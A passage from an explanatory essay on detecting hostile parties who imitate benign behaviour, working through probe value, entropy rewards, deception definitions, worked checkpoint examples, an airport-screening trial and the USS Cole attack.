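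Lowering the alarm threshold to catch more attackers is reasonable when misses are very harmful and analysts keep checking the alarms. If they come to skip half of them, a detection rate of 95% becomes 47.5% in practice, and the lower threshold could catch fewer attackers than the higher one. Attackers can also exploit this inattention. Axelsson cites advice from 1948 that an intruder should attack an alarm system during working hours, when the staff are used to false alarms and more likely to be lax.

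## Choosing a probe and knowing what it is worth

An observer who is too unsure to act can often collect more evidence first. Doing so has drawbacks, such as frightening a harmless traveller with a flare or letting an attacker gain ground while the guard hesitates. A probe can be worth these drawbacks only if at least one possible reaction would change the observer's decision. For example, a flare does only harm if the guard intends to stop the party however it reacts.

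*Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments* (2024) defines the value of information as the expected reward from gathering information first, minus the expected reward from the best alternative action. The observer should gather information if this value is positive, and otherwise get on with its task.

### The tagging game

Unlike the checkpoint game, Shen's game penalizes wrong decisions. An officer meets a cloaked stranger who is equally likely to be an enemy or an ally. The officer gains 10 points for tagging an enemy, loses 20 for tagging an ally, and loses another 0.2 for each attempt. The officer's probe identifies the stranger correctly 80% of the time. To discourage overuse, the officer loses 0.25 points for the first probe, 0.50 for the second, and 0.25 more for each one after that than for the one before.

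In the full game, both players also move around a square board. A tag works only within 2.5 units and before the stranger jumps into the river. The calculation here omits movement, and the officer can either tag at any moment or leave with a payoff of zero.

If p is the belief that the stranger is an enemy, tagging earns on average

10p − 20(1 − p) − 0.2 = 30p − 20.2,

which is positive when p is above 0.673. At even odds tagging would lose 5.2 points, so an officer without a probe walks away. With a probe, half of all results are "enemy". Such a result raises the belief to 80%, where a tag is worth 3.8 points. After an "ally" result the officer walks away as before. The probe therefore earns 1.9 points on average, or 1.65 after its cost.

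| Results so far | Belief | Best payoff without another probe | Average payoff with one more | Cost of that probe | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0 (walk away) | 1.90 | 0.25 | 1.65 |
| One "enemy" | 80% | 3.80 (tag) | 5.46 | 0.50 | 1.16 |
| One "ally" | 20% | 0 (walk away) | 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| Two "enemy" | 94% | 8.04 (tag) | 8.04 | 0.75 | −0.75 |

After an "ally" result, one more probe can raise the officer's belief that the party is an enemy to 50% at most, and at 50% the officer still walks away. After two "enemy" results, an "ally" result on a third probe would lower the belief only to 80%, and the officer would still tag. In both cases, another probe would give the officer some information but no benefit, because it couldn't change the decision.

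The starting belief matters for the same reason. A single first probe is worth its 0.25 points only if the belief is between about 36% and 88%. Below that range, an "enemy" result either doesn't justify a tag or justifies it by too little to make up for those points. Above it, the officer does better to tag straight away. At even odds, no probe can be worth more than 4.9 points, which is what a free probe that was always right would earn, because half the time it would reveal an ally and the officer would walk away.

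The table values each probe as if it were the last. An officer who plans further ahead gets more from the first probe, because they can probe again if the results conflict. With the best plan, the starting position is worth about 2.5 points instead of 1.65. That plan includes a second probe after an "ally" result, in the hope of a run of "enemy" results, but the expected gain from this is only 0.01 points, so walking away is nearly as good.

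Planning software often underestimates the value of information. Many programs estimate an action's worth by simulating possible futures, and *Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments* points out that they tend to simulate information-gathering actions too few times because the reward arrives many steps later.

### Measurements and chosen reactions

The stranger can't influence what the officer's probe measures, but the approaching party chooses how to react to the guard's probes at the checkpoint. An opponent can therefore make the guard's probes less informative.

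Shen makes a similar distinction between two kinds of hidden information. Bayes' rule can recover a fact without bias when it is hidden by sensor noise or a limited field of view. But when the evidence is another agent's choices, the observer must interpret them using a model of the opponent, and the resulting belief is likely to be biased because a real opponent is unlikely to follow the model exactly.

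The tagging payoffs show how large the resulting loss can be. Suppose the officer could fire a flare instead of using its probe, and that allies, like the travellers at the checkpoint, keep walking after one flare in ten. The example assumes the enemy's behaviour, uses even odds, and leaves out the cost of the probe or flare.

| Evidence | Belief if it points to an enemy | Value to the officer |
|---|---|---|
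| Flare, enemy walks on 90% of the time | 90% | 3.40 |
| Flare, enemy walks on 50% of the time | 83% | 1.44 |
| Flare, enemy walks on 30% of the time | 75% | 0.46 |
| Flare, enemy walks on 20% of the time | 67% | 0 |
| Measurement that is right 80% of the time | 80% | 1.90 |

The flare is much better than the measurement against an enemy that makes little effort to hide. It is worse than the measurement once the enemy ignores the flare and walks on less than about 59% of the time, and a single flare becomes worthless before the enemy imitates an ally perfectly. An enemy that ignores two flares in ten still behaves differently from an ally, and an officer with enough flares could tell them apart, but seeing one flare ignored no longer raises the officer's belief that the party is hostile enough to justify a tag.

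An officer who planned for the enemy in the top row but met the one in the fourth would lose slightly on average by using the probe. The officer would tag every stranger that defied a flare, believing each had a 90% chance of being an enemy when the true figure was 67%.

The measurement keeps its advantage only if the opponent can't influence the result. If a checkpoint scans identity documents, an attacker who can forge one partly controls what the scan shows. Opponents can also be limited in which reactions they can choose. For example, someone who lies about coming from a town can answer a question about it, but can't reliably answer correctly without knowing the town.

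### Paying for certainty

Because the guard at the checkpoint has no decision to make, Shen and How reward it for certainty itself. If b is the belief that the party is hostile, the guard receives in each round

b ln b + (1 − b) ln(1 − b),

minus the penalty for the probe it used. This expression is the negative of the belief's entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. It is 0 when the guard is certain either way and falls to its lowest value, −0.69, at a belief of 50%. Firing a flare at a traveller, with its penalty of 0.7, costs the guard about as much as a round of complete uncertainty.

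If the guard's beliefs are accurate, the reward is the average logarithm of the probability that the guard gives to the party's true type. The party is hostile with probability b, and in that case the guard has given the truth a probability of b. Otherwise, the guard has given the truth a probability of 1 − b.

The table applies it to one probe at a prior of 10%, again assuming an undisguised attacker that proceeds 90% of the time. Uncertainty is in nats.

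| Probing action | Average uncertainty removed | Average penalty | Net gain over the nine later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand signal | 0.050 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Loudspeaker | 0.084 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Flare | 0.146 | 0.63 | 0.40 |

If the guard collected the reward for only one round, every probe would produce a net loss, and the hand signal's would be the smallest. But the guard is rewarded for its certainty in every round, so it keeps benefiting from whatever it learns early. The last column adds up those later rewards, using the game's discount of 5% a round, and the flare does best. This calculation assumes that the guard would learn nothing more after the first round, which exaggerates the benefit of learning early. Even so, a harsh probe is generally easier to justify at the start of an encounter than near the end.

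A serious weakness of an entropy reward is that it rewards certainty even when certainty changes no decision. In the tagging game, a second probe removes an average of 0.13 nats of uncertainty whether the first result was "enemy" or "ally", so an officer guided by an entropy reward would value it equally in both cases. But before the deduction for using it, the probe is worth 1.66 points after "enemy" and nothing after "ally".

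The entropy reward also doesn't depend on the threshold for acting. If a guard should act above 20%, a rise in its belief from 15% to 25% changes what it should do, but the reward is negative because the belief has moved closer to 50%. For a rise from 90% to 99%, the reward is positive even though the decision stays the same.

Some measures of uncertainty are more directly tied to the decision than entropy is. *Myopic Policy Bounds for Information Acquisition POMDPs* (2016) mentions the probability of error as one alternative. An observer that guesses the more likely type is wrong with probability b or 1 − b, whichever is smaller, and a probe lowers this error probability on average only if some reaction would change the guess. *Task-Directed Exploration in Continuous POMDPs for Robotic Manipulation of Articulated Objects* (2022) uses a reward for reducing only the uncertainty that is relevant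 to a robot's task. Designers who add such a reward to an ordinary one must choose its weight, which sets how much harm or delay a unit of certainty is worth.

Entropy is still a sensible choice when the observer doesn't know which decision its belief will inform. For example, a sentry who reports to several commanders with different thresholds can't tailor the evidence to any one of them.

### Choosing where to look

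An observer can also gather information by moving to a better vantage point. *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* gives the example of an observer that can place one monitor to find out which of two goals a person is walking towards. A monitor on the stretch of path that leads to both goals will almost certainly trigger, so the observer will learn very little from it. If the monitor is past the fork, on the way to one goal, a trigger suggests that the person is heading for that goal, and no trigger suggests the other.

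The paper's observer knows the possible goals but not which one is true. Its reward is the sum of the squares of the probabilities it assigns to them, which equals the probability it can expect to assign to the true goal. With two goals, the reward is 0.5 when the observer considers them equally likely and 1 when it is certain, so it favours certainty much as the entropy reward does.

In the experiments, a simulated walker headed for one of three possible goals on a grid of 10 by 10 or 20 by 20 cells with obstacles, taking detours for reasons the observer couldn't see. The observer moved around the same grid and saw only a five-by-five patch in front of it. The researchers ran 50 tasks for each combination of grid size and starting distance. They counted a task as a success if the observer assigned a probability above 50% to the true goal at the end.

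| Observer's method | Small grid, close start | Large grid, close start | Large grid, distant start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves at random | 24% | 28% | 12% |
| Searches for the walker, then follows | 66% | 54% | 16% |
| Heads for the walker's likeliest position | 82% | 80% | 60% |
| Plans ahead by simulation | 82% | 86% | 30% |

The two better methods outperformed the other two partly because they treated an empty view as evidence that the walker was elsewhere, and so perhaps bound for a different goal. The other two ignored empty views. When the researchers gave both kinds of inference the same observations, the kind that used empty views did better in every setting.

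Planning ahead helped when the walker started nearby but did worse than the simple rule when the walker started far away. On the large grids, the planner looked only about four moves ahead on average, and it received a strong reward only when it saw the walker. If the walker was ten cells away, that reward was usually too many moves ahead for the planner to foresee. This is another instance of the delayed-reward problem, which the paper suggests addressing with deeper search.

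The walker in these experiments doesn't know that anyone is watching, and the observer's movements don't affect the walker. These assumptions are realistic for a drone high above a road. At a checkpoint, an attacker who knew where the monitor was could take the other branch or double back later, so the success rates don't apply to hostile parties who expect to be watched.

### Baiting an intruder

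Shinde, Doshi and Setayeshfar (2020), in *Active Deception using Factored Interactive POMDPs to Recognize Cyber Attacker's Intent*, studied a defender whose probes could expose it. An intruder had already broken into a decoy computer, so the defender knew the intruder was hostile but not whether it aimed to steal private data, tamper with critical data or gain a lasting foothold. The early steps of all three look much alike in the computer's logs.

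As probes, the defender used bait: it could plant fake private files or fake critical files, add a weakness for the intruder to exploit, or mislead the intruder about its access rights. The logs gave only a noisy record of most activity, but the defender could detect without error when the intruder touched a decoy file. The intruder could still choose which file to touch, but touching the wrong sort would bring it no closer to its aim. Its choice was therefore evidence of that aim, as long as it believed the files were real.

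The researchers ran 30 simulated trials, drawing the intruder's aim at random each time.

| Defender | Average steps before the intruder left | Longest stay |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses baits as it learns | 5.90 | 9 |
| Plants no baits | 4.30 | 7 |
| Plants every bait at the start | 3.26 | 5 |

Planting both kinds of valuable data at once was worse at keeping the intruder engaged than planting nothing. The intruder expected a computer to hold only one kind, so finding both made it suspect a trap and leave. The adaptive defender waited for the first signs of what the intruder was looking for and then offered only that. Its belief often settled on the true aim within six steps. On a real computer, with attacks run by a program, the adaptive defender again kept the intruder longer than the fixed defenders did and became almost certain of the intruder's aim.

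These intruders were programs that followed fixed policies and didn't suspect decoys at the start. In Shinde and colleagues' model, intruders that initially saw even a 10% chance of decoys often left quickly. An observer choosing a probe therefore has to consider what the probe reveals about the observer, because the opponent can respond by leaving, and then the observer learns nothing more.

### Checkable questions at the airport

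At many airports, security agents probe passengers by asking routine questions and watching for suspicious signs such as agitation or avoiding eye contact. Shy and anxious travellers show these signs too, so the signs' likelihood ratio may be close to 1.

The psychologists Thomas Ormerod and Coral Dando developed an alternative called Controlled Cognitive Engagement. An agent starts a friendly conversation, uses open questions to get the passenger to commit to an account, and then asks about something the passenger should know if the account is true. Someone who claims to have studied at Oxford, for example, might have to explain how to get from the railway station to the university. The agent repeats this on about three topics and watches for answers that become short or evasive. The questions differ for each passenger, so a liar can't rehearse the answers.

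*Finding a needle in a haystack* (Ormerod and Dando, 2015) compared the two methods in a randomised, double-blind trial at international airports. Agents using the new method detected 66% of deceptive passengers, compared with less than 5% for those watching for suspicious signs.

Bower reports in *Right questions could help spot devious air passengers* that the deceptive passengers were volunteers. Over eight months, 204 of these mock passengers went through security, about one for every 1,000 real passengers. Each had a false background and a week to prepare it. They received the equivalent of about $95, and twice that if they fooled the agent. The researchers randomly assigned 79 of 162 agents from seven European airports to two weeks of training, and all but two passed. Interviews lasted about three minutes with either method.

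Agents flagged less than 1% of real passengers with either method. If the false alarm rate was as high as 1%, a flag had a likelihood ratio of 66 under the new method and at most 5 under the old one. With one liar per 1,000 genuine passengers, about 6% of the new method's flags would then be correct, against at most 0.5% of the old method's. The exact false alarm rate matters a great deal, because at 0.1% about 40% of the new method's flags would be correct. The researchers also could not tell how many of the real passengers flagged were lying.

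The questions work as a probe because they are easy for honest people and hard for liars. *Aviation security by consent using the Controlled Cognitive Engagement (CCE) alternative screening programme* (Dando and Ormerod, 2020) reports a survey of 120 real passengers at Heathrow during the same trial. Agents using the new method asked about 10 questions and drew out 203 words containing 18 separate pieces of information, while agents using the old method asked 27 questions and drew out 26 words containing one. Passengers rated the new interviews as more enjoyable and no less acceptable, which suggests that the better probe was no greater burden on innocent people, although one passenger objected that their history was none of the airline's business.

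Practice did not seem to help the liars much. Inside Science's *New Airport Screening Method Catches More Than 20 Times As Many Liars* (2014) reports that agents using the new method repeatedly caught mock passengers who went through more than once. This suggests that a reaction to the screening is harder to fake than staying put after a flare. But the mock passengers were paid volunteers with a week to prepare, and a determined attacker could study a cover story for months.

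The low stakes may also have made the old method look worse than it is. Mark Frank, a psychologist at the University at Buffalo, told Bower that mock passengers might have shown no signs of nervousness because they faced no danger of arrest or disgrace. He added that the audio recordings could not show whether body language had helped agents catch the passengers. The trial is strong evidence that checkable questions expose people who lie about their background for money, but weaker evidence that watching for signs would miss 95% of real attackers. It has little bearing on an attacker who travels under a true identity and lies only about the purpose of the trip.

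Ormerod and Dando have a commercial interest in the result. Their 2015 slides, also titled *Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, say that they market their products through a company named after the method. The slides give detection rates of 63% and 74% at two dates five months apart, compared with 2.7% and zero for the old method. The University of Westminster's promotional page *Making airports safer and kinder* gives 72% instead of the published 66%.

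The Heathrow survey did not test detection, and the evidence for the detection rate still appears to come from the original trial. Outside researchers disagreed about whether the method was ready to use. Judee Burgoon of the University of Arizona told Inside Science that nobody should use it without more validation. Tim Levine of Korea University called the results "jaw-dropping" and wanted airports to adopt the method at once and keep tracking its performance, provided it flagged no more honest passengers than before.

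## Imitating benign behaviour and what it does to detection

The mock passengers at the airports deceived security agents by telling false stories. An attacker at the checkpoint can deceive the guard without speaking, by standing still when a flare goes off. How much this impairs detection depends on how closely the attacker copies travellers' behaviour and whether the guard expects this imitation.

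### Lying, deceiving and doing damage

Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, defines a lie as a statement that the speaker believes is false, given the accepted meaning of its words, whether or not anyone else believes it. A statement or action is deceptive if the deceiver could have said or done something else that would have left the observer with more accurate beliefs.

Lying and deceiving can each happen without the other. Someone who overpraises a job candidate in a reference is lying, but deceives nobody if every employer discounts such letters. A true statement can deceive if the speaker chooses it to mislead. Standing still at a checkpoint can also deceive, although it can't be a lie because it has no accepted meaning.

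Sobel makes "further from the truth" exact. Action m is deceptive if there is another available action n, which would have left the truth at least possible in the observer's eyes, such that

belief after m = p × (belief after n) + (1 − p) × (a belief that rules out the truth),

with p below 1. In the earlier example with a 10% prior, an attacker who walks on through a flare raises the guard's belief that it is hostile to 50%, while one who stays lowers it to 1.2%. The second belief is a blend of 2.4% of the first and 97.6% of complete certainty that the party is a traveller, so staying is deceptive. Taken literally, the formula also covers a traveller who blunders through a flare and looks hostile. Sobel describes deception as deliberate, which excludes that case.

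So nobody can deceive an observer whose beliefs don't respond to behaviour. Sobel also separates deception from damage, which occurs only if the observer ends up worse off. Suppose a guard stops anyone it thinks is more than 20% likely to be hostile, and it puts an approaching attacker at 95%. If the attacker obeys a flare, it deceives the guard into lowering that estimate to 68%, but gains nothing because the guard still stops the attacker.

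An attacker that stays put is also bluffing, in Sobel's sense. It gives up ground only because the guard doesn't know it is an attacker, much as a poker player bets heavily on a weak hand only because the other players can't see it.

### Imitation, ambiguity and false aims

A hostile party is imitating when it chooses to react as a benign one would. A party can also hide its aim by behaving ambiguously, in a way that fits several aims about equally well, so that the observer's belief hardly changes. Or it can feign a different aim, which moves the observer's belief towards the wrong answer.

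Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Dynamic Games of Asymmetric Information for Deceptive Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated both behaviours. A drone has 40 time steps to reach one of two harbours, labelled Normandy and Calais, while a pursuing drone tries to end up close to it. The pursuer knows where both harbours are but not which one is the target. An ambiguous evader starts by flying towards the midpoint between them. At a higher deception setting, it veers towards the wrong harbour first and turns later.

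At the checkpoint, an attacker who reacts to flares exactly as travellers do can either leave the guard's belief unchanged or mislead the guard, depending on the guard's opponent model. A guard who knows about the imitation learns nothing from an obeyed flare, but one who expects attackers to ignore flares wrongly takes every obeyed flare as evidence of innocence.

An attacker who imitates travellers well also ignores some hand signals. Travellers ignore four in ten, and only about one traveller in 165 obeys ten in a row. A guard who had learned that attackers obey too often could therefore pick out an attacker who obeyed every signal.

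### A formula for partial imitation

Shen and How generate their attackers from a rule with two parts. The first describes an attacker who cares only about getting closer. It chooses each reaction with a probability proportional to

e^(α × Q),

where Q is the total discounted reward it can expect if it reacts that way now and plays as well as possible afterwards. The parameter α is the attacker's rationality. At zero it chooses at random, and as α grows it picks the better reaction more reliably.

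The second part pulls this behaviour towards a traveller's. The attacker uses the probabilities π that minimise

KL(π | goal-seeking behaviour) + β × KL(π | benign behaviour),

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the same measure that gave the guard's average gain in evidence per flare. The parameter β is the level of deception. At zero the attacker makes no attempt at disguise, and as β grows its behaviour approaches a traveller's.

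With only two possible reactions, the minimum has a simple form:

odds of proceeding = (goal-seeking odds)^(1/(1 + β)) × (benign odds)^(β/(1 + β)).

After a flare, the odds are 9 to 1 that the undisguised attacker assumed in the earlier examples proceeds, and 1 to 9 that a traveller does. If β is 1, these odds cancel out and an attacker imitating a traveller proceeds half the time. If β is 2, it proceeds 32% of the time.

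The published reward also gives a rough idea of Q. In the first of ten rounds, stepping forward is worth about 1.2 more than staying, assuming the attacker collects its reward for each new position and would advance in every later round. A purely goal-seeking attacker would then step forward 77% of the time with an α of 1 and 92% with an α of 2.

Shen and How draw α and β uniformly from the range 1 to 2. By the same rough calculation, their attackers walk through a first flare between 26% and 53% of the time. So the attackers the guard trains against all put real effort into disguise, but none is a perfect imitator. An attacker who plans badly is harder to pick out here, because the checkpoint attracts it less and imitation has more influence. With β at 1, it walks through the first flare 38% of the time if α is 1, compared with 53% if α is 2.

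This rule fixes the degree of imitation in advance, whatever the guard comes to believe.

### Ten flares against an imitator

A simpler description of partial imitation makes the effect on detection easier to calculate. Suppose the attacker reacts as a traveller would in a share q of the rounds, chosen at random, and otherwise proceeds with probability 0.9. After a flare, it proceeds with probability

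0.9 × (1 − q) + 0.1 × q = 0.9 − 0.8q.

In the example above, a q of 0.5 gives the same behaviour as a β of 1, and a q of about 0.72 gives the same behaviour as a β of 2. The values of q, like the 0.9, are assumptions.

The guard fires ten flares and raises an alarm if the party walks on through at least three of them.

| Share of rounds spent imitating (q) | Chance of walking through a flare | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
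|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | about 100% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 95% | 7% |
| 0.8 | 26% | 50% | 7% |
| 1 | 10% | 7% | 7% |

The false alarm rate does not change, because travellers behave the same way whatever attackers do. A guard who monitored only false alarms would not notice that detection had worsened. With 100 attackers among 1,000 parties, raising q from 0 to 0.8 cuts the total number of alarms from 163 to 114, which the guard could easily mistake for a fall in the number of attackers.

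An undisguised attacker walks through nine flares on average, and three are enough to trigger the alarm. The attacker can therefore halve its advances with almost no effect on detection, and most of the loss in detection comes from imitation beyond that point.

A guard who knows that attackers imitate benign behaviour can lower the cutoff to keep catching them. The next table shows what is needed to keep detection near 95% or above. The last column assumes 900 travellers.

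| Share of rounds spent imitating (q) | Advances needed for an alarm | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Travellers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 99.8% | 0.015% | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 95% | 7% | 63 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 95% | 65% | 586 |
| 1 | 0 (flag everyone) | 100% | 100% | 900 |

Against an undisguised attacker, the guard could wait for seven advances before raising the alarm and still catch almost 99% of attackers. At a q of 0.8, it has to flag anyone who advances after even one flare to catch 95 of 100 attackers. That rule also flags 586 of 900 travellers, so only about one alarm in seven is for a real attacker. Against a perfect imitator, the detection rate equals the false alarm rate at every cutoff.

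### Learning less and learning the wrong thing

When attackers imitate benign behaviour, the guard learns less from each reaction, even if it knows how much they imitate. If it doesn't know, the reactions can also mislead it.

The table shows both for an attacker facing flares. The middle columns are for a guard who knows q, and use Wald's approximation for the number of flares needed to raise the belief from 10% to 99%. The last column shows how far, in nats, an average flare moves the log-odds towards "hostile" for a guard who still assumes that attackers proceed 90% of the time.

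| Share of rounds spent imitating (q) | Evidence per flare if the guard knows q | Flares needed | Movement per flare if the guard assumes 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.76 | 4 | +1.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 13 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 66 | −1.05 |
| 1 | 0 | no number is enough | −1.76 |

Ten rounds are usually too few for a well-informed guard to reach 99% confidence if a hostile party imitates benign behaviour even half the time. That guard's belief still moves toward the truth on average, except against a perfect imitator, where it doesn't move at all.

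When q is 0.5, the guard with the wrong model learns nothing on average, because the attacker defies and obeys flares equally often and the two reactions cancel out. When q is higher, the guard becomes more confident with each flare that the attacker is a traveller.

In general, the average movement of the guard's log-odds is

KL(actual behaviour | benign behaviour) − KL(actual behaviour | assumed hostile behaviour).

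The first term is the evidence a guard with the right model would gain, and the second is the penalty for having the wrong model. When q is 0.5, both terms are 0.51, so they cancel. When q is 0.8, the evidence shrinks to 0.10 and the penalty grows to 1.16. The guard's belief moves towards whichever of its two models is closer to the attacker's actual behaviour, and a heavily disguised attacker is closer to the traveller model.

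Two guards can therefore draw very different conclusions from the same record. Say the prior probability that a party is hostile is 10%, and the party defies three flares and obeys seven. A guard who knows that attackers imitate travellers 80% of the time raises that probability to 33%, because such an attacker defies flares 2.6 times as often as a traveller does. A guard who assumes that attackers never imitate travellers lowers it to about 0.002%.

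The second guard may do worse than one who never looked. Suppose a warning has raised the prior probability of hostility to 30%, and the guard should stop anyone above 20%. The first guard, who knows that attackers imitate perfectly, learns nothing from the reaction and keeps stopping everyone. This is hard on travellers, but it is the right decision given the harm each kind of error does. The second guard, who has the wrong model, sees the party obey one flare, lowers the estimate to 4.5% and lets the attacker through. The attacker has left the first guard uncertain but, by Sobel's definition, has deceived only the second.

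### What imitation costs the attacker

The table shows how far the attacker advances on average in ten rounds and the reward it can expect for its final position under Shen and How's formula.

| Share of rounds spent imitating (q) | Units gained against flares | Reward for final position | Units gained against hand signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 1.37 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.63 | 6.5 |
| 0.8 | 2.6 | 0.29 | 5 |
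| 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 4 |

An attacker that imitates benign travellers perfectly loses eight of its nine units against flares but only five against hand signals. Imitation loses the attacker more when nearly all travellers obey the probe, so the flare helps the guard even when it reveals nothing.

With the alarm set at three advances, going from no imitation to half takes the attacker 4 units and lowers its chance of being caught by only 5 percentage points. Going from half to 80% takes another 2.4 units and lowers that chance by 44 points, and going from 80% to perfect imitation takes 1.6 more and lowers it by 43. An attacker that imitates at all therefore has reason to do it thoroughly, at least if the guard doesn't change the cutoff in response.

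### Is a perfect imitator harmless?

These costs suggest a comforting argument:

1. A hostile party does harm by behaving differently from a benign one. At the checkpoint, it does so by getting closer than a traveller would.
2. A perfect imitator reacts to every probe just as a traveller does.
3. It therefore gets no closer than a traveller, and does no more harm.
4. If it tried to do more harm, it would have to depart from benign behaviour, and the departure would be evidence against it.

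The conclusion is that an attacker whom the guard can't detect is one it doesn't need to detect.

The argument holds within Shen and How's game. A perfect imitator facing ten flares ends about 11 units from the checkpoint, as an average traveller does. With the alarm set at three advances, no strategy lets an attacker gain more than two units without triggering it, because the alarm counts the same steps that would do the harm.

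But nothing happens after the game's ten rounds. We can add a final move in which the guard lets an unflagged party through the gate, and an attacker who gets through sets off a bomb. The attacker now needs to imitate benign behaviour only until that move. Premise 2 still holds in every round the guard watches, but it fails in the final move. Premise 4 remains true, but the evidence comes only with the explosion, too late to be useful.

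An attacker who imitates a traveller still reaches the checkpoint eventually. A traveller advances 0.4 units per hand signal, so an attacker who reacts the same way covers the 12 units in about 30 rounds. Imitation slows the attacker down, but one who needs to perform only a single decisive act may have enough time.

An attacker's past imitation also slows the guard's response if the guard wrongly expects attackers to be undisguised. If such a guard starts with a 10% probability of hostility, it puts the odds at 1 in 387 million after the attacker obeys nine flares and defies one. If the attacker then drops the disguise and walks forward, it has to defy nine more flares in a row before the guard thinks it as likely hostile as not, whereas one would have been enough at the start of the encounter.

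The comforting argument therefore holds when harm builds up through many small departures from benign behaviour and the observer has time to respond between them, as with an embezzler who must take a little every month to get rich. It fails when a single act does all the harm and the attacker can perform it from a place that benign parties also reach.

### The attack on USS Cole

On 12 October 2000, the American destroyer USS Cole was refuelling in Aden harbour, Yemen, when two men in a small boat came alongside and blew themselves up. The explosion killed 17 sailors and wounded about 40. Holman's report for the broadcaster PBS, *The U.S.S. Cole Investigation*, put the blast almost two hours after the ship docked and described it as the first successful terrorist attack on a modern American warship.

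According to an EBSCO encyclopedia article, the two men made friendly gestures as they came closer. That detail doesn't come from an official report, but it fits a harbour where small boats had ordinary reasons to approach. The Los Angeles Times' *Cole Probe Raises Security Questions* describes harbour craft that came to handle the ship's mooring lines and take away its garbage, apparently without sailors boarding them for inspection. The Navy originally said that the attackers' boat had reached the ship as part of a contracted team.

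The attack is close to the case in which the comforting argument fails. Ordinary work boats came right up to the ship, so the attackers could approach as those boats did and then do all the damage with a single act. They gave up nothing they wanted by appearing friendly, whereas an attacker who stands still at the checkpoint gives up the chance to get closer.

Officials disagreed about whether better precautions would have stopped the attack on the USS Cole. The record of a May 2001 hearing, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Lessons Learned from the Attack on U.S.S. Cole* (2002), includes both views. The Navy's investigating officer found that the captain had failed to carry out half of the 62 required protective measures. The ship had carried out only seven of the 19 measures that might have prevented the attack or reduced its effects. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Tragedy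 Update* (2001), the neglected measures that might have helped included identifying approaching small craft.

Admiral Robert Natter, who commanded the Atlantic Fleet, reviewed the findings and concluded that even the full set of measures "would not have detected, deterred, or thwarted the attack". The head of the Navy, Admiral Vern Clark, agreed, saying in the Department of Defense's *Navy Announces Results of its Investigation on USS Cole* (2001) that the captain had lacked the specific intelligence, focused training, equipment and on-site security support needed to defend against such an attack.

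Both views are judgements about something that didn't happen, so the record can't settle them. But the two measures would not work equally well against imitation. Calling to a boat and asking its business is a probing action, and men with a prepared answer could pass it as easily as a garbage crew. A plausible answer would therefore have a likelihood ratio close to 1, which supports Natter's view. If every unexpected boat must wait at a safe distance, an attacker who keeps coming reveals its intent while there is still time to act. One who imitates a law-abiding crew has to stay out of range, and is then as harmless as the comforting argument assumed all imitators to be.

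Asking a boat to wait also doesn't require the crew to suspect anyone in particular. Suppose one approaching boat in 10,000 is hostile, and a friendly wave reveals nothing about which one. Opening fire on a boat would be right only if failing to stop a hostile one were at least 9,999 times as bad as killing an innocent crew. Asking the boat to wait does so little harm that even a 0.01% chance of an attack could justify it.

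Such a distance was hard to enforce. The Cole carried two small boats that could have patrolled around it, and the rules called for the ship to be able to launch patrol boats at 15 minutes' notice. One Navy officer told the Los Angeles Times that the crew could not launch them during refuelling, because the fuel barge blocked the side where they had to be lowered.

The Department of Defense's *DoD USS Cole Commission Report* (2001) summarises the findings of a commission that looked for wider lessons, led by two retired officers, General William Crouch and Admiral Harold Gehman. The commission judged the rules on when ships may use force to be adequate and recommended no change. It wanted ships in transit to move from "an entirely reactive posture" to one that deters attackers, and to receive intelligence about terrorist threats in the places they were about to visit. Such intelligence would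 have changed the crew's prior estimate of how likely an approaching boat was to be hostile, which matters most when the boat's behaviour reveals little. Defense Secretary William Cohen had written that nobody in the chain of command fully appreciated the danger to ships from the water during a port call or refuelling stop.

### How different the types have to be

The attackers' boat was heading for the same place as the work boats, so the attackers never had to stop imitating them. Huang and Zhu's evader, however, eventually has to turn, because its target is a different harbour from its decoy.

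In the simulations, the evader starts to turn about halfway through the 40 steps. Until then the pursuer's belief wavers, and afterwards it quickly settles on the right harbour. The evader could turn later, but it would then be far from its target with few steps left, and would need a great deal of effort to reach it. The more weight the evader gives to staying ambiguous, the further from its true target it finishes.

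Huang and Zhu turn this into a definition. An observer is deceivable up to a given step if, whatever its starting belief, it has at most a small chance of identifying the other party's type by that step. The observer has identified the type once its belief in the true type rises above a set threshold and stays there. The definition includes a deadline because identifying an attacker after the attack does not help.

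An observer is easier to deceive when the types it must distinguish are similar. The pursuer can tell the two kinds of evader apart more easily when the harbours are further from each other. The evader also has to identify the pursuer, which may be one of two models that get different speeds from the same control effort. When the slower model had a rating of 0.3 and the faster one's was less than about 0.36, the evader couldn't reliably tell which it faced within the 40 steps. Only the slower pursuer gained by imitating the other model.

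At the checkpoint, a guard who starts with a 10% prior that the approaching party is hostile is nearly always more than 99% sure of it after ten flares if the attacker is undisguised. If the attacker imitates benign behaviour and the guard knows q, the guard becomes that sure in only 38% of encounters when q is 0.5 and 0.06% when q is 0.8, and never against a perfect imitator.

Waiting for certainty can be a mistake even if certainty would eventually come. Huang and Zhu compared their pursuer, which acts on its current belief at every step, with one that stays put until it has identified the target. The waiting pursuer's total cost grew exponentially with the time identification took. If identification took more than 34 of the 40 steps, the pursuer would have done better to follow the evader's path one step behind, without inferring anything.

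These results describe a pursuer who knows how each type of evader plans its route and only has to work out which type it faces, so they are close to a best case for the observer. A guard who is wrong about how attackers behave can make mistakes even when the types are easy to tell apart. This happens to the guard who expects undisguised attackers once attackers imitate benign behaviour more than half the time.

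## What happens when both sides expect deception

In the last section, the attackers imitated travellers to the same degree whatever the guard did. An attacker who can choose will imitate them more when imitation works. A guard who expects this will trust good behaviour less, which makes imitation less worthwhile, and in equilibrium the two effects balance.

### A single encounter

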